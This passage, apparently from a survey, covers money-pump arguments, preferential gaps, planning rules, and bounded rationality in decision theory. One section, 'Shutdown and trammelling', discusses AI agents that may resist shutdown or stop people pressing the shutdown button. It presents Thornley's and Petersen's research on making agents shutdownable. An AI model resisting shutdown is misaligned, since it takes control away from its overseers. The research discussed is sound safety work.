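The logarithmic chooser is a counterexample to the simplest form of the argument, because the preferences she applies to each menu satisfy all four axioms and she still chooses a dominated combination.

Gustafsson calls it "myopic" to assess each choice as if it were the only one you would ever make. He finds the standard money pump unconvincing partly because someone with foresight can escape it. His own arguments concern people who look ahead, so that a dominated result can be blamed on their preferences rather than on a lack of foresight.

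The same test can separate bad bracketing from bad preferences. The logarithmic chooser avoids the dominated result if she considers both decisions together, so her preferences are not at fault. The woman with Allais's preferences considers everything and still pays the cent. Gustafsson argues that she could not rationally stick to a plan of refusing both offers. If so, her preferences are at fault.

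Gustafsson also holds that if a sequence of choices is irrational but the person's beliefs and preferences are not, at least one of the choices must be irrational. For the logarithmic chooser, the obvious candidate is a choice she made without considering the other decision she faced.

### From undominated results to expected utility

The inference from incoherent preferences to a dominated result also fails. Consider someone who values a gamble at one tenth of its average payoff plus nine tenths of its worst payoff. She values a 90% chance of $5 million at $450,000, so she prefers a certain $1 million. She values a 45% chance of $5 million at $225,000 and a 50% chance of $1 million at $50,000, so she prefers the 45% chance of $5 million. These are the preferences Allais described, and they are inconsistent with expected utility maximization.

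Yet she never chooses a dominated combination from menus of independent gambles, because her rule is one of the weighted averages that Mu and colleagues proved safe.

A defender of this view can reply that she is safe from a dominated result only when no chance event comes between her choices. In Gustafsson's version of the coin toss, she would pay up to $175,000 to prevent the later offer. He considers it irrelevant that she may never meet such an offer, because whether she is rational shouldn't depend on the situations she happens to face. So the requirement to avoid dominated results supports expected utility only if it applies to every possible sequence of decisions and rational people cannot avoid those results by planning. Gustafsson's critics dispute the claim about planning, especially for agents with preferential gaps.

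People can also choose well from a full menu without having orderly preferences between pairs. In *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, Levy (2014) uses the philosopher John Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, staying at home to visiting Rome, and mountaineering to staying at home. Maurice thinks it cowardly to stay at home when he could be in the mountains, but not when the alternative is Rome. Offered all three, he can happily choose Rome. Levy concludes that preferences between pairs need not determine what someone wants from the whole set. Similarly, most of Tversky and Kahneman's respondents chose A with D from separate menus, but none chose that pair from the joint menu.

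### The reply that conduct is incoherent

Defenders can accept that the logarithmic chooser has respectable preferences on each menu and still call her incoherent. Wentworth and Lorell hold that coherence concerns revealed preferences, those an observer can infer from an agent's actions. Yudkowsky likewise claims only that a coherent agent acts as if it had consistent utilities. On this view, she is incoherent because her choices as a whole fit no utility function that rises with her total wealth. Every such function ranks the opposite choices higher, since they pay £6 more whichever way the coin falls.

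The philosopher David Lewis made a similar point about Dutch books. Someone vulnerable to one has "two contradictory opinions about the expected value of the very same transaction" (quoted in Levy), even though she will probably never meet a bookmaker who can exploit her. Exchanging A and D for B and C is worth exactly ten pence. A person who accepts the whole exchange but refuses both halves when she sees them separately has contradicted herself about what it is worth.

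This reply is correct, but it changes the conclusion. Her conduct is incoherent, but that no longer implies that anything is wrong with her attitude to risk, and her error may have been narrow bracketing.

The distinction affects how she should avoid dominated results. If her preferences were defective, she would have reason to replace them, and becoming risk-neutral would protect her from dominated results even if she still bracketed narrowly. But she would then gamble in both of her original decisions, and that combination is worse by her logarithmic utility than the one she would get by keeping her preferences and adding up the results.

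## The view that planning matters, not complete preferences

Gustafsson's critics usually make their case for planning with an example of preferential gaps that involves no risk.

Suppose a woman owns a Fabergé egg, and a dealer has found her lost wedding album. She prefers neither to the other, and adding $100 to either would not change that. Call the egg plus $100 A, the egg alone A−, and the album B. She prefers A to A− but has a preferential gap between B and each of the other two.

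She starts with A and swaps it for B, which her preferences permit because she doesn't prefer A to B. The dealer then offers her A− for B. Her preferences permit this swap too, and she accepts, which leaves her with her original egg and $100 less than she started with.

If she had been indifferent between A and B, she would have refused the second swap, because someone who likes A and B equally, and likes A more than A−, also likes B more than A−. With a preferential gap, she has no such reason to refuse, because a small change to either option still leaves her without a preference between them.

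The two swaps are an example of narrow bracketing. Each time, she compares what she has with what the dealer offers, so she never compares A− with A. If she were offered all three options at once, she would not choose A−.

The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested the case in 1997, and Gustafsson discusses it in *Money-Pump Arguments*. It differs from most money pumps because the agent's preferences permit the loss but don't require it, so she could have declined either swap without acting against any preference.

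### Elga's two bets

Imprecise beliefs can lead to a similar result. In 2010 the philosopher Adam Elga described someone with so little evidence about a claim H that she can't give it a single probability. She can say only that the probability lies between 0.1 and 0.8. She knows that she will receive offers of two bets, one straight after the other:

- The bet against H loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false.
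- The bet on H wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false.

| Choice | If H is true | If H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Accept both | +$5 | +$5 |
| Accept only the bet against H | −$10 | +$15 |
| Accept only the bet on H | +$15 | −$10 |
| Refuse both | $0 | $0 |

If the probability of H is p, the bet against H is worth 15 − 25p dollars on average. This is $12.50 when p is 0.1 and −$5 when p is 0.8. The bet on H is worth 25p − 10 dollars, which runs from −$7.50 to $10 over the same range. Each bet has a negative value at some probability that she takes seriously, so a permissive rule for imprecise beliefs lets her refuse each one. If she refuses both, she gives up the $5 that accepting both would guarantee.

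No single probability p of H would justify both refusals for someone who cares only about average payoffs. She would refuse the bet against H only if p were at least 0.6, and the bet on H only if p were at most 0.4.

Elga concluded that perfectly rational people do not have imprecise probabilities. As Yan explains in *Seeming Incomparability and Rational Choice*, Elga argued that there is no adequate account of how such probabilities could constrain a rational person's choices. A rule that permits someone to refuse both bets lets them give up the $5, but anyone who defends a rule against the second refusal has to explain why an earlier refusal should matter when the bet and the evidence have not changed.

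### Thornley's rule

The philosopher Elliott Thornley accepts that an earlier choice can matter. He proposes a rule that agents with preferential gaps should never choose an option they like less than one they have already turned down.

In the first example, the woman turns down A when she swaps it for B. When the dealer then offers her A− for B, the rule forbids her to accept because she likes A− less than A, and she keeps B. She could also have kept A at the start, so the rule lets her end with either A or B and excludes only A−.

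The rule also works for Elga's bets if "options" include the combinations of bets a person could have held. Suppose she refuses the bet against H. She has then turned down the chance to hold both bets, which would have paid a sure $5. Refusing the bet on H as well would leave her with nothing, which she likes less than $5, so the rule requires her to accept that bet. The rule allows this because she has no preference between the bet on H alone and a sure $5, since the bet's value to her runs from −$7.50 to $10. If she had accepted the bet against H, she could have accepted or refused the bet on H.

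Thornley proves that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences, given three assumptions:

- Its strict preferences are transitive.
- It knows in advance which trades it will be offered.
- It can predict its later choices and take them into account.

To see why, suppose she turns down X and must later choose between Y and Z. The rule constrains her only if she prefers X to one of them, say Y, and it then requires her to take Z. This would go against her preferences only if she preferred Y to Z. But since she prefers X to Y, she would then also prefer X to Z, so both later options would be worse than X. She would have foreseen this and kept X.

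If she doesn't know which trades are coming, or cannot reason about them, she may still end up with A−. Thornley, like Gustafsson, would not blame that loss on her preferences.

A rule about rejected options doesn't prevent every loss. Suppose she starts with only the egg, and the dealer will swap it for the album and then swap the album for the egg plus $100. If she keeps the egg, she misses a sure $100 without ever choosing something worse than an option she has turned down. Thornley therefore also gives a more general rule, which he calls Caprice after a similar rule by the philosopher Brian Weatherson. Under this rule, an agent with incomplete preferences brackets broadly by comparing whole sequences of trades. It rules out any sequence whose result is worse than another's and chooses arbitrarily among the rest.

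Whether the reply succeeds also affects the case for transitivity, independence and continuity, because Gustafsson's arguments for them all assume completeness. Thornley concludes that without a sound argument for completeness, money pumps do not establish the other three axioms either. An agent with preferential gaps could then avoid dominated results without maximizing expected utility.

### Petersen's theorem

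Thornley's proof covers simple sequences in which the agent knows what is coming. In 2023, AI alignment researcher Sami Petersen extended the result to longer sequences and to chance events. He wanted to show that agents with incomplete preferences can avoid two kinds of vulnerability. An agent is exploitable if its preferences can compel it to accept a sure loss. It fails to be opportunistic if its preferences merely permit a sure loss or a missed sure gain, as they do with A, B and A−.

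Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, applies two tests to each plan an agent could follow:

- The plan must be acceptable now. The agent first eliminates every plan that it likes less than another available plan. It then eliminates any plan that it likes exactly as much as one of those it has eliminated.
- No other plan that passed the first test at an earlier stage was better than this one.

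After the woman swaps A for B, a plan to accept A− passes the first test, because she has no preference between A− and B. It fails the second, because a plan to keep A was available earlier and was better.

The theorem assumes that there are finitely many plans, that the agent's preferences over plans remain stable, and that the agent never ranks each option in a series at least as good as the next while ranking the last strictly better than the first. This last condition is weaker than full transitivity.

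Petersen proves that under these conditions, a plan that is permissible at the start remains permissible as the agent carries it out, and no impermissible plan becomes permissible later. An agent that reconsiders its plans at every step can therefore end only with results it found acceptable at the start.

When chance events come between this agent's choices, a further condition is that the probability of an event must not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. An agent that works backwards from its final choices doesn't need this condition, but Petersen shows that it can still miss a sure gain if it doesn't also use the second test.

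His proofs use precise probabilities, so they do not directly cover Elga's bettor, but they do rebut the claim that preferential gaps must eventually lead a competent planner to a dominated result.

### Whether rejected options should matter

Gustafsson can accept all this and still object to the rule. Suppose the woman's sister inherited an identical album and has never owned the egg. The dealer offers each of them the egg alone for her album. The sister may accept, since she has no preference between the egg and the album. Thornley's rule forbids the woman to accept, although she has the same preferences and faces the same choice.

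Gustafsson assumes that this difference in their pasts is irrelevant. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* identifies this assumption as Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that whether an option is rational depends only on what can still happen from that point on. If separability is true and the sister may rationally accept, then the woman may too. The rule could then be a habit that happens to protect her, but she would not be rationally required to follow it.

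In another of Gustafsson's arguments, the person's preferences and a principle of caution together force her to take the loss. Under this principle, she should avoid a later decision that could leave her worse off but not better off. A critic can reply that she doesn't need to avoid the decision if she can make it well. The principle is persuasive only if she cannot count on herself to do so, which the planning view disputes.

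An objection to sticking with past plans has more force against someone with cyclic preferences. She can avoid paying to end up where she started only by refusing, at some point, an option she strictly prefers. Thornley points out that a person with preferential gaps never has to do this. Her past choice only decides between options when she has no preference between them.

Yan shares Gustafsson's view that rejected options are irrelevant but draws the opposite conclusion about the person. *Seeming Incomparability and Rational Choice* presents three principles that each seem plausible:

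- It is less rational to follow a sequence of choices that you know will end worse than another available sequence than to follow one that you don't know will end worse.
- One sequence can be more rational than another only if some of the choices within it are more rational.
- One option can be more rational than another only if the values of the available options favour it. (This applies to choices in which only those values matter.)

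These principles are inconsistent. Suppose a woman turns down the egg with $100 and takes the album. She can then keep the album or swap it for the egg alone, and the first principle favours keeping it. Another woman turns down the album with $100 and takes the egg. She can then keep the egg or swap it for the album alone, and the first principle favours keeping the egg. By the second principle, this difference must come from the final choices, since each woman has already made her first. But both final choices are between the same egg and the same album, so by the third principle the album would have to be both favoured over the egg and not favoured over it.

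Yan rejects the first principle. If each choice is permissible, a person who trades A for B and B for A− is no less rational than someone who keeps A, even though she ends up with less.

Yan argues against letting rejected options count by comparing them to sunk costs. The money already spent on a half-dug canal is no reason to finish it. Similarly, in Yan's view, the chance to have A is gone once the woman holds B, so it should not affect what she does next.

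One could reply that people swayed by sunk costs normally choose an option that is worse from now on, while people who follow Thornley's rule never do. Yan accepts this difference. If finishing the canal and abandoning it are now equally good, the owner may finish it because she has already dug half, but she doesn't have to. In the same way, a person may use rejected options to choose between the egg and the album, but is not rationally required to.

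This concession gives Thornley most of what he needs. He asks whether capable agents with preferential gaps must either accept dominated results or lose their gaps. To avoid both, they need only a rule that they may follow without going against their own preferences.

To argue that the loss is not irrational, Yan compares one person choosing at two times to two parents choosing for their child. One parent picks A or B. The other can keep that choice or replace it with a slightly worse version of the option the first parent rejected (A− or B−). Both parents have the same preferences, including the same gaps. Neither can get a result they prefer by changing only their own choice, so Yan holds that neither is irrational even if the child ends up with A−. The prisoner's dilemma is a more familiar case in which two people each choose rationally and both do worse than they could have.

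The comparison between one woman and two parents is weakest when it comes to planning. A woman choosing for herself can decide on both choices at once and remember what she decided. Yan assumes that she cannot commit herself in advance, and on that assumption it may be right that neither choice is irrational. But if she could have planned and didn't, she seems open to a criticism that applies to neither parent.

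### When planning conflicts with preference

The planning reply is less attractive when a person's preferences are complete but change as she learns more. Elga and Gustafsson (2026) argue in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* that this happens to people who care whether their evidence is ambiguous.

They give the example of a patient choosing between three medical procedures, each of which will either cure or kill the patient. Doctors have studied one in depth and know that it works half the time. The other two are new. Exactly one of them would work, but nobody knows the odds for either. A patient who prefers the well-studied procedure to each of the new ones is ambiguity-averse.

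Suppose someone can bet on a coin toss or on a claim that is hard to assess, such as the existence of extraterrestrial life. All the bets have the same two payoffs. She prefers a bet on heads to a bet that extraterrestrial life exists, and a bet on tails to a bet that it doesn't. No single probability of extraterrestrial life could explain both preferences.

She is about to learn whether the two claims match. They match if the coin landed heads and there is life, or if it landed tails and there is no life. If she learns that they do, a bet on heads pays exactly what a bet on life pays, so she no longer prefers one to the other. The same is true of a bet on tails and a bet against life.

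If they don't match, she will either like the bet on life at least as much as the bet on heads or still prefer the bet on heads. In the first case, she will lose her current preference for heads whichever answer she gets. In the second case, a bet against life pays the same as a bet on heads, and a bet on tails pays the same as a bet on life, so she will prefer the bet against life to the bet on tails. She prefers tails now and will not prefer it after either answer, so she again expects to lose a preference.

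Elga and Gustafsson then show how this change can lead to a loss. Suppose she expects to lose her preference for the bet on heads. She holds a version of that bet with, say, a dollar taken off each payoff, which she still prefers to the bet on life. If she does nothing, she will learn whether the claims match and then be offered a swap for the bet on life. Because of the missing dollar, she will strictly prefer to swap after either answer. She knows this now and would rather lose another few cents than end up with the bet on life, so she pays to avoid both the information and the offer. She could have kept her bet for free by declining every offer.

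The argument assumes that her preferences are complete and transitive, including after she learns something. It also assumes that once she has ruled out a possibility, payoffs in that possibility no longer affect her preferences, and that a small enough penalty never reverses a strict preference. Finally, it assumes that she predicts her later choices and takes them into account. Elga and Gustafsson give a variant for people who do not look ahead. They present the argument as more general than earlier ones because it doesn't rely on a particular theory of ambiguity, or on people expecting to choose rationally after making an irrational choice.

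A plan to keep the bet on heads would spare her the penalty, but she would have to carry it out at a time when she strictly preferred to swap. Thornley's defence of planning doesn't cover this case, because it depends on the plan never conflicting with a strict preference. Someone defending planning here would need the stronger view that a rational person can follow a plan even when it goes against her present preferences.

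The argument also doesn't apply to Thornley's own case, because it assumes completeness. For people whose ambiguity aversion comes from incomplete preferences, Elga and Gustafsson refer to Gustafsson's separate arguments. They also accept that, to support their conclusion about irrationality, someone would still have to show that suitable preferences are safe from money pumps and answer the objections to treating vulnerability to money pumps as a sign of irrationality.

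### Subagents

AI researchers argue more about what capable agents will become than about what rationality requires. In *Why Subagents?*, John Wentworth defended incomplete preferences as a model of real systems. One of his examples is an agent that won't trade anchovy pizza for mushroom or mushroom for anchovy, so nobody can lead it from one to a worse version of the other. Wentworth suggested treating such an agent as a committee of subagents, each with its own utility function and a veto over trades.

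Four years later, Wentworth and Lorell withdrew this defence in *Why Not Subagents?*. Suppose the agent also prefers pepperoni to mushroom but has a preferential gap between anchovy and each of them. It starts with mushroom and can trade it for anchovy, then anchovy for pepperoni. One subagent vetoes the first trade, and the agent keeps mushroom when it could have had pepperoni.

Wentworth and Lorell argue that the subagents would do better to agree in advance on which trades to accept, or on the probability of accepting each. Suppose that without an agreement, the agent would accept each trade half the time. It would end with mushroom half the time, and with anchovy and pepperoni a quarter of the time each. The subagents could instead agree always to make the first trade and to make the second three quarters of the time. The agent would still end with anchovy a quarter of the time, but it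 would get pepperoni the rest of the time, so neither subagent has reason to object.

An agent that follows such an agreement has a settled way to choose between options it previously could not rank. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that agents with incomplete preferences will tend to complete them, and that an agent that avoids dominated strategies will maximize a utility function.

Thornley replies that the veto causes the problem. The committee judges each trade by itself, whereas an agent following Caprice would compare whole sequences of trades. It would see that keeping mushroom is worse than trading twice, and would end with anchovy or pepperoni. An agreement could not lead to an outcome the agent prefers to this. If the agent does not foresee the second trade, it will not know that it has missed a chance to get pepperoni, so the loss gives it no reason to change its preferences.

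Wentworth objects that an agent can look ahead without knowing which trades it will be offered. He suspects that small examples make Caprice look better than it would in a world with many possible trades, because they implicitly rule out most of those trades.

Thornley answers that the agent can treat an uncertain future trade as a gamble. Suppose someone cares about love and money but has no exact exchange rate between them. The weight she gives love could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, with the rest going to money. An accounting career scores 0 for love and 10 for money. A music career scores 10 for love and 0 for money, but comes with a 10% chance of moving to a better accounting job that scores 11 for money.

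On average, starting as a musician gives her 9 for love and 1.1 for money. Starting as a musician is worth 5.84 if love has a weight of 0.6 and 4.26 if it has a weight of 0.4, while accounting is worth 4 and 6 respectively. She has a preferential gap between the two, so neither choice is dominated by her own standards.

Someone might still think that she should start as a musician. At worst she ends up with a career that she doesn't like less than accounting, and at best she gets a better accounting job. But this reasoning leads to a cycle. Let A and B be two options with a gap between them, and let a plus or a minus mark a slightly better or worse version. Suppose the gap survives these changes, and consider four prospects that depend on one coin:

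| Prospect | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | B |
| 2 | B− | A+ |
| 3 | A | A |
| 4 | A− | B+ |

Each of prospects 1 to 3 is better than the next on one side of the coin, with a preferential gap on the other. Prospect 4 is better than prospect 1 on tails, with a gap on heads. If this were enough to require a preference, a person with these gaps would have to prefer 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4, and 4 to 1, which is a cycle. She therefore has good reason to reject the principle that requires these preferences.

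Wentworth and Lorell's argument is stronger for an agent that doesn't look ahead but was shaped by a designer or a training process that does. Thornley accepts that a designer might then do better by filling in the agent's preferences. Whether this helps depends on which trades are likely. Suppose the agent must choose between A and B. Choosing A is a mistake if B would have led to A+, and choosing B is a mistake if A would have led to B+. If the two situations are equally likely and the agent chooses A with probability p, it makes a mistake with probability

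0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5.

No choice of p improves this. If the first situation has a 60% probability, always choosing B reduces the chance of a mistake to 40%. To reduce it further, the designer would have to make the agent look ahead, and the agent could then use Caprice.

### Shutdown and trammelling

Thornley defends preferential gaps because he wants to use them to make AI agents safer. In *The shutdown problem*, he looks for preferences that would keep an agent useful without giving it a reason to resist being shut down. An agent with complete preferences may resist shutdown if it prefers a long run of activity to a short one, and may try to cause its own shutdown if it prefers the short run. Exact indifference would avoid both problems, but any small improvement to either run would make the agent prefer that run.

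Thornley therefore proposes training agents to have incomplete preferences. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* defines preferences by behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it reliably chooses that option, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. The training aims for an agent that has preferences between runs of the same length but none between runs of different lengths. Such an agent could try to do well before shutdown without giving anything up to change when shutdown happens.

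This proposal fails if capable agents tend to complete their preferences. Thornley's rule might itself cause this. Each time the agent turns down an option, the rule excludes some later choices, and after enough decisions the agent might act as if it had complete preferences. Petersen calls this trammelling.

Petersen argues that trammelling doesn't occur for an agent that knows which decisions it may face. His example is a mule that cannot rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up. But this doesn't mean the mule prefers hay, since it could just as well have set off towards the water. Petersen acknowledges that this part of his case is a conceptual argument, not a theorem.

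His theorems deal with agents that discover possibilities they had never considered. If a discovery reveals new sequences of choices but no new results, there is no trammelling, but new results can cause it. Suppose the woman believes she faces a single choice between A and B, and takes the album. The dealer then surprises her by offering the egg alone. She has to refuse because she turned down A, even though she has no preference between the egg and the album.

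Petersen proves that this effect has a limit. He sorts results into classes so that the agent can compare any two results in the same class but no two in different classes. The agent can still choose arbitrarily among the best results from each class, however many decisions it has made.

The limit requires a clean division into classes, which ordinary preferential gaps often don't allow. If the dealer added $1 million to the album, the woman would presumably prefer it to A. She could then compare the album plus the money with both A and B, but she still couldn't compare A with B, so no such division would be possible. Thornley's agents fit the theorem better because they are meant to have no preference between runs of different lengths, however good either run is, so each length would form its own class.

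The argument about the mule does not satisfy Wentworth. When it comes to shutdown, he cares about what an agent does after it has chosen a plan. If it randomly picks a plan in which nobody presses the shutdown button, and then works to carry it out, it may stop people from pressing the button. On his view, the trammelling has happened all at once at the start. Petersen agrees that permitting several plans is not enough to make an agent safe to shut down, and relies on further conditions in Thornley's proposal to prevent this behaviour. He had not yet proved how his rule would work with those conditions.

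Thornley also concedes that an agent may have no reason to keep its preferential gaps. An agent that prefers X to Y will usually resist a change that would make it choose Y. But if the agent has a gap between X and Y, acquiring a preference for X would only lead it to choose something it already finds acceptable. Thornley calls this a serious limitation. He suggests training agents to value keeping their current pattern of preferences, but would not want to rely on that training.

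## The view that limited computation justifies narrow brackets

As the number of decisions grows, a planner soon has too many whole sequences of choices to compare. Two yes-or-no decisions have four combinations, but forty have 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion. Considering them at one per second would take nearly 35,000 years.

Theorists of bounded rationality, who study how people choose with limited time, memory and attention, think that a sensible person divides her decisions into groups small enough to handle. Her total will sometimes be worse than it could have been, but the effort she saves is worth more to her than the loss.

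### When the search can be avoided

If the values of the results simply add, she can make forty separate comparisons and ignore the combinations. This shortcut can fail for several reasons:

- Her utility for the total is curved, so how much she minds one risk depends on which others she takes. This matters only when there is risk. If every option is a sure sum, she can take the largest sum from each menu.
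- The decisions share a constraint, such as a budget. A price can sometimes separate them again, as Robert's price per life did.
- The options complement each other, as a left shoe and a right shoe do.

Even then she may not have to check every combination. Whether a faster method exists is a question for computer science.

### Tractable and NP-hard problems

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves every case of it in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the problem's description. If the time grows with the square of the number of decisions, going from 40 decisions to 80 multiplies it by four. If the time doubles with each added decision, as it does when she checks every combination, the same change multiplies it by 1.1 trillion.

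This standard of tractability is loose. It includes methods that take n^100 steps for n decisions, which no one could use, and adding a very long column of figures, which most people find hard.

NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, whether or not they are quick to find. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP. In a 2018 poll of theoretical computer scientists, 88% of respondents believed it.

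### Camara's theorem

The economist Camara (2021), in *Computationally Tractable Choice*, uses this conjecture to connect limited computation with bracketing. In his model, a person picks one gamble from each of n menus and ends up with a list of n results, such as the income from each of her investments. He makes three assumptions about her choices:

- They are rational, in the sense that they maximize the expected value of some continuous utility function of the whole list.
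- They are tractable, so some method could produce them in polynomial time whatever the menus contain.
- They are symmetric, so it makes no difference to her which investment produces which income.

Camara proves that if P ≠ NP, the decision-maker's utility for a list of results must be the sum of a separate utility for each result. Someone with such a utility function makes the same choices as a narrow bracketer.

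The theorem implies that if an investor cares only about her total income and is risk-averse, no tractable method will maximize her expected utility in every case. Her utility for the total can be a sum of separate utilities only if it is linear, which would make her risk-neutral. Even with CARA preferences, no such method exists, because the gambles may be correlated.

The proof shows that a person who always chose well could solve a puzzle known to be NP-hard. Suppose a host is deciding which of forty people to invite. She has a list of requests such as "invite Ann or leave out Bob", and doing either satisfies the request. The puzzle is to find the guest list that satisfies the most requests.

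Suppose someone must choose a ticket marked "invite" or one marked "leave out" for each person. A draw picks one request at random, and each ticket that satisfies it wins one piece of fruit. She can eat only one piece before the rest spoils, so she needs only one winning ticket. Her chance of having one equals the share of requests that the matching guest list would satisfy. If she could always find the best set of tickets, she could always find the best guest list.

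Camara adjusts the payoffs to cover other utility functions. If utility is the square of the total, for example, two winning tickets would count four times as much as one. He therefore splits each request into three equally likely cases with different payoffs. Her expected utility is then 14/9 if her tickets satisfy the request in one way or both, and 6/9 if they don't satisfy it.

A single draw decides all these tickets, so they are strongly correlated. The theorem has much less bearing on the independent gambles that Rabin and Weizsäcker study. Camara's format describes each gamble by listing the ranges of one random number in which it pays. Describing forty independent coin tosses this way would take about a trillion ranges, which would make the description as long as the search.

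Independent gambles can also be much easier to combine. Suppose each of forty decisions is between two gambles, and each gamble gives an even chance of two whole-pound sums between £0 and £100. Utility is again the square of the total, so expected utility is the square of the average total plus the variance of the total. Because the gambles are independent, their variances add. She can therefore take the decisions in turn and record only the highest variance possible for each average total she could have reached so far. There are at most 8,001 possible averages, so she needs about 640,000 small calculations instead of a trillion.

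In *Tractable Choice*, Camara responds to the more general objection that people aren't computers. He says the theorem needs only the assumption that people cannot quickly solve problems thought to be fundamentally hard.

The second is that a problem can count as intractable because of a few rare cases. If a method takes a minute in 99% of cases and a year in the rest, a sensible person might stop after a minute and settle for something worse. Camara agrees that this may be reasonable, but it isn't rational by the usual definition, which requires the best choice every time. He concludes that the definition of rationality needs to change.

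### Brackets that depend on other decisions

Without symmetry, a tractable chooser can account for some connections between choices. Suppose someone is choosing between ten cities and deciding whether to buy each of forty products. A winter coat is worth more to her in Chicago than in Los Angeles, but once she has settled on a city, the coat's value doesn't depend on whether she buys a hammock. She can decide on every product for every city, which takes 400 small decisions, and then compare the ten cities. Checking every combination of city and purchases would mean considering 11 trillion options.

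Camara calls the general method dynamic choice bracketing. The chooser takes her decisions in a fixed order. For each one, she works out the best choice for each way she might settle the few related decisions still open. As she settles those, she fills in the earlier choices.

The method is fast only if the size of each bracket grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of the total number of decisions. With 1,000 decisions, for example, brackets of about ten are manageable, because ten yes-or-no decisions have 1,024 combinations.

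Under a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP, Camara proves that every rational and tractable chooser behaves as if she used this method. Her utility function can therefore contain only limited connections between decisions. To measure these connections, he draws a dot for each decision and a line between any two whose effects on utility don't separate. He then deletes dots and merges connected ones to find the largest possible group in which every dot has a line to every other. The size of this group must also grow no faster than the logarithm of the number of decisions.

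This freedom doesn't help someone who cares only about total income. If her utility is curved, every source of income is connected to every other, so the group contains all of them and she is left with narrow bracketing.

Ke and Zhang also let a person evaluate one source of income in light of another. In their model, she can violate the independence axiom, whereas Camara's bracketers always satisfy it.

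### Good results from choices that look irrational

A person who cannot find the best combination of choices might settle for one that is nearly as good. Camara shows that finding a nearly optimal combination may require her to choose in ways that do not look rational.

His proof uses a set of menus like the following. A machine draws a number from 1 to 100. In the first decision, she chooses between a ticket that pays £1 if the number is 1 and a ticket that pays £1 if it is 99 or 100. In the second, she chooses between a ticket for 2 and another ticket for 99 or 100, and the decisions continue this way up to 98. Her utility is the square root of her total winnings.

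In each choice considered separately, a ticket for two numbers is better than a ticket for one, so a narrow bracketer takes the ticket for numbers 99 and 100 all 98 times. She has a 2% chance of winning £98 and otherwise gets nothing. If she had taken the other ticket each time, she would have had a 98% chance of winning £1.

Camara also considers what computer scientists call a greedy rule. A chooser who follows it takes the decisions in order and counts what she has already chosen, but assumes that later decisions will pay nothing. Her first ticket is for 99 or 100. In the second decision, another such ticket would raise her winnings on those numbers from £1 to £2, which adds less to her utility than a 1% chance of £1 when she would otherwise have nothing. She therefore picks number 2, and then every number up to 98.

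| Rule | Winnings | Average winnings | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose each ticket separately | 2% chance of £98 | £1.96 | 0.20 |
| Always take the single number | 98% chance of £1 | £0.98 | 0.98 |
| Greedy rule | 99% chance of £1 | £0.99 | 0.99 |

With more decisions of this kind, the narrow bracketer's share of the best available utility falls towards zero. Camara proves that, for many utility functions, this share also falls towards zero for every tractable chooser who satisfies the expected utility axioms, including those who use dynamic brackets. The greedy rule secures at least half of the best available utility if extra income never lowers utility and each extra pound is worth no more than the last.

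However, the greedy rule violates the continuity axiom, because earlier decisions take absolute priority over later ones. No continuous utility function could explain her choices. Camara calls this conflict a trilemma. For many aims, a person's choices can be any two of rational, tractable and approximately optimal, but not all three.

When a person's choices fit no utility function, coherence theorists infer that her preferences are defective. On Camara's result, she may instead have an ordinary utility function that she cannot maximize exactly. A rule that approximates that function may then serve her better than one that exactly maximizes a different function.

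### Near-decomposable decisions

In Camara's theorems, two decisions count as connected even if the connection is very weak. Herbert Simon, who founded the study of bounded rationality, argued in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) that weak connections are often safe to ignore for a time. He called a system nearly decomposable if its parts interact strongly within groups and only weakly between groups. In an office building, for example, heat moves quickly between cubicles in the same room but slowly through the walls. Over a few minutes, a cubicle's temperature depends almost entirely on its own room. Over a day, the other rooms matter too, but mainly through their average temperature.

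Decisions can have a similar structure. A concert and a dinner may compete for the same evening, but neither has much effect on which pension a person should choose. The person can bracket the evening's choices together and review their total spending once or twice a year.

Small gambles are nearly decomposable from the rest of a person's finances. Someone with £10,000 and logarithmic utility has a risk premium of about a tenth of a penny for gamble B, the 25% chance of £10. She can ignore her other decisions when she considers B, because her utility is almost linear over such a small range. But for the same reason, she should prefer B to the sure £2.40, since B is worth ten pence more on average. So near-decomposability can justify a narrow bracket, but not being as cautious about £10 as she might be about her savings.

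### Attention and separate budgets

People may also bracket narrowly because it takes effort to find out what they want. In *Choice Simplification*, Kőszegi and Matějka (2020) show how this can lead someone to set a fixed budget for each kind of spending.

In their simplest example, a person divides her spending between two goods, such as concerts and plays. Her taste for each varies independently, with a variance of one. Before spending, she can learn one thing: her taste for concerts, her taste for plays, the difference between them or their sum. A number s between −1 and 1 measures how well one good substitutes for the other, and is negative if they are complements. What she doesn't know costs her, on average,

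¼ × [variance of the difference / (1 − s) + variance of the sum / (1 + s)].

Both variances are 2 before she learns anything. If s is 0.5, she loses 1 from not knowing the difference and about 0.33 from not knowing the sum. Learning her taste for only one good would halve both variances and reduce her total loss by about 0.67. She therefore does best to learn the difference, which tells her which of two similar evenings out she would enjoy more.

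She can't infer anything about the sum from the difference, so her total spending stays at the level that suits her average tastes. If that level is 4 and concerts and plays both become one unit more appealing than usual, she still spends 4, although with full information she would spend about 5.3. She therefore has a budget for entertainment even though her money is not divided into separate pots.

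If the goods are complements, she learns the sum instead. She then adjusts her total spending but always buys the two in equal amounts. Kőszegi and Matějka suggest that this may explain why some people divide their retirement savings equally among whatever funds are available.

They extend the analysis to many goods in nested categories and let the person learn as much as she likes, though learning takes effort. The more effort attention takes, the narrower her budgets. If attention takes less effort, her total spending in a category varies, though less than it would with full information. The model also predicts that close substitutes will share a budget.

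These budgets are the best she can do once she counts the effort of attention, so this is a stronger defence of narrow brackets than the number of combinations alone. It depends on her being able to work out what deserves her attention, which is itself a complex problem. Kőszegi and Matějka think it more realistic that people find good budgets by trial and error and make a habit of what has worked.

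### Two decisions on one sheet

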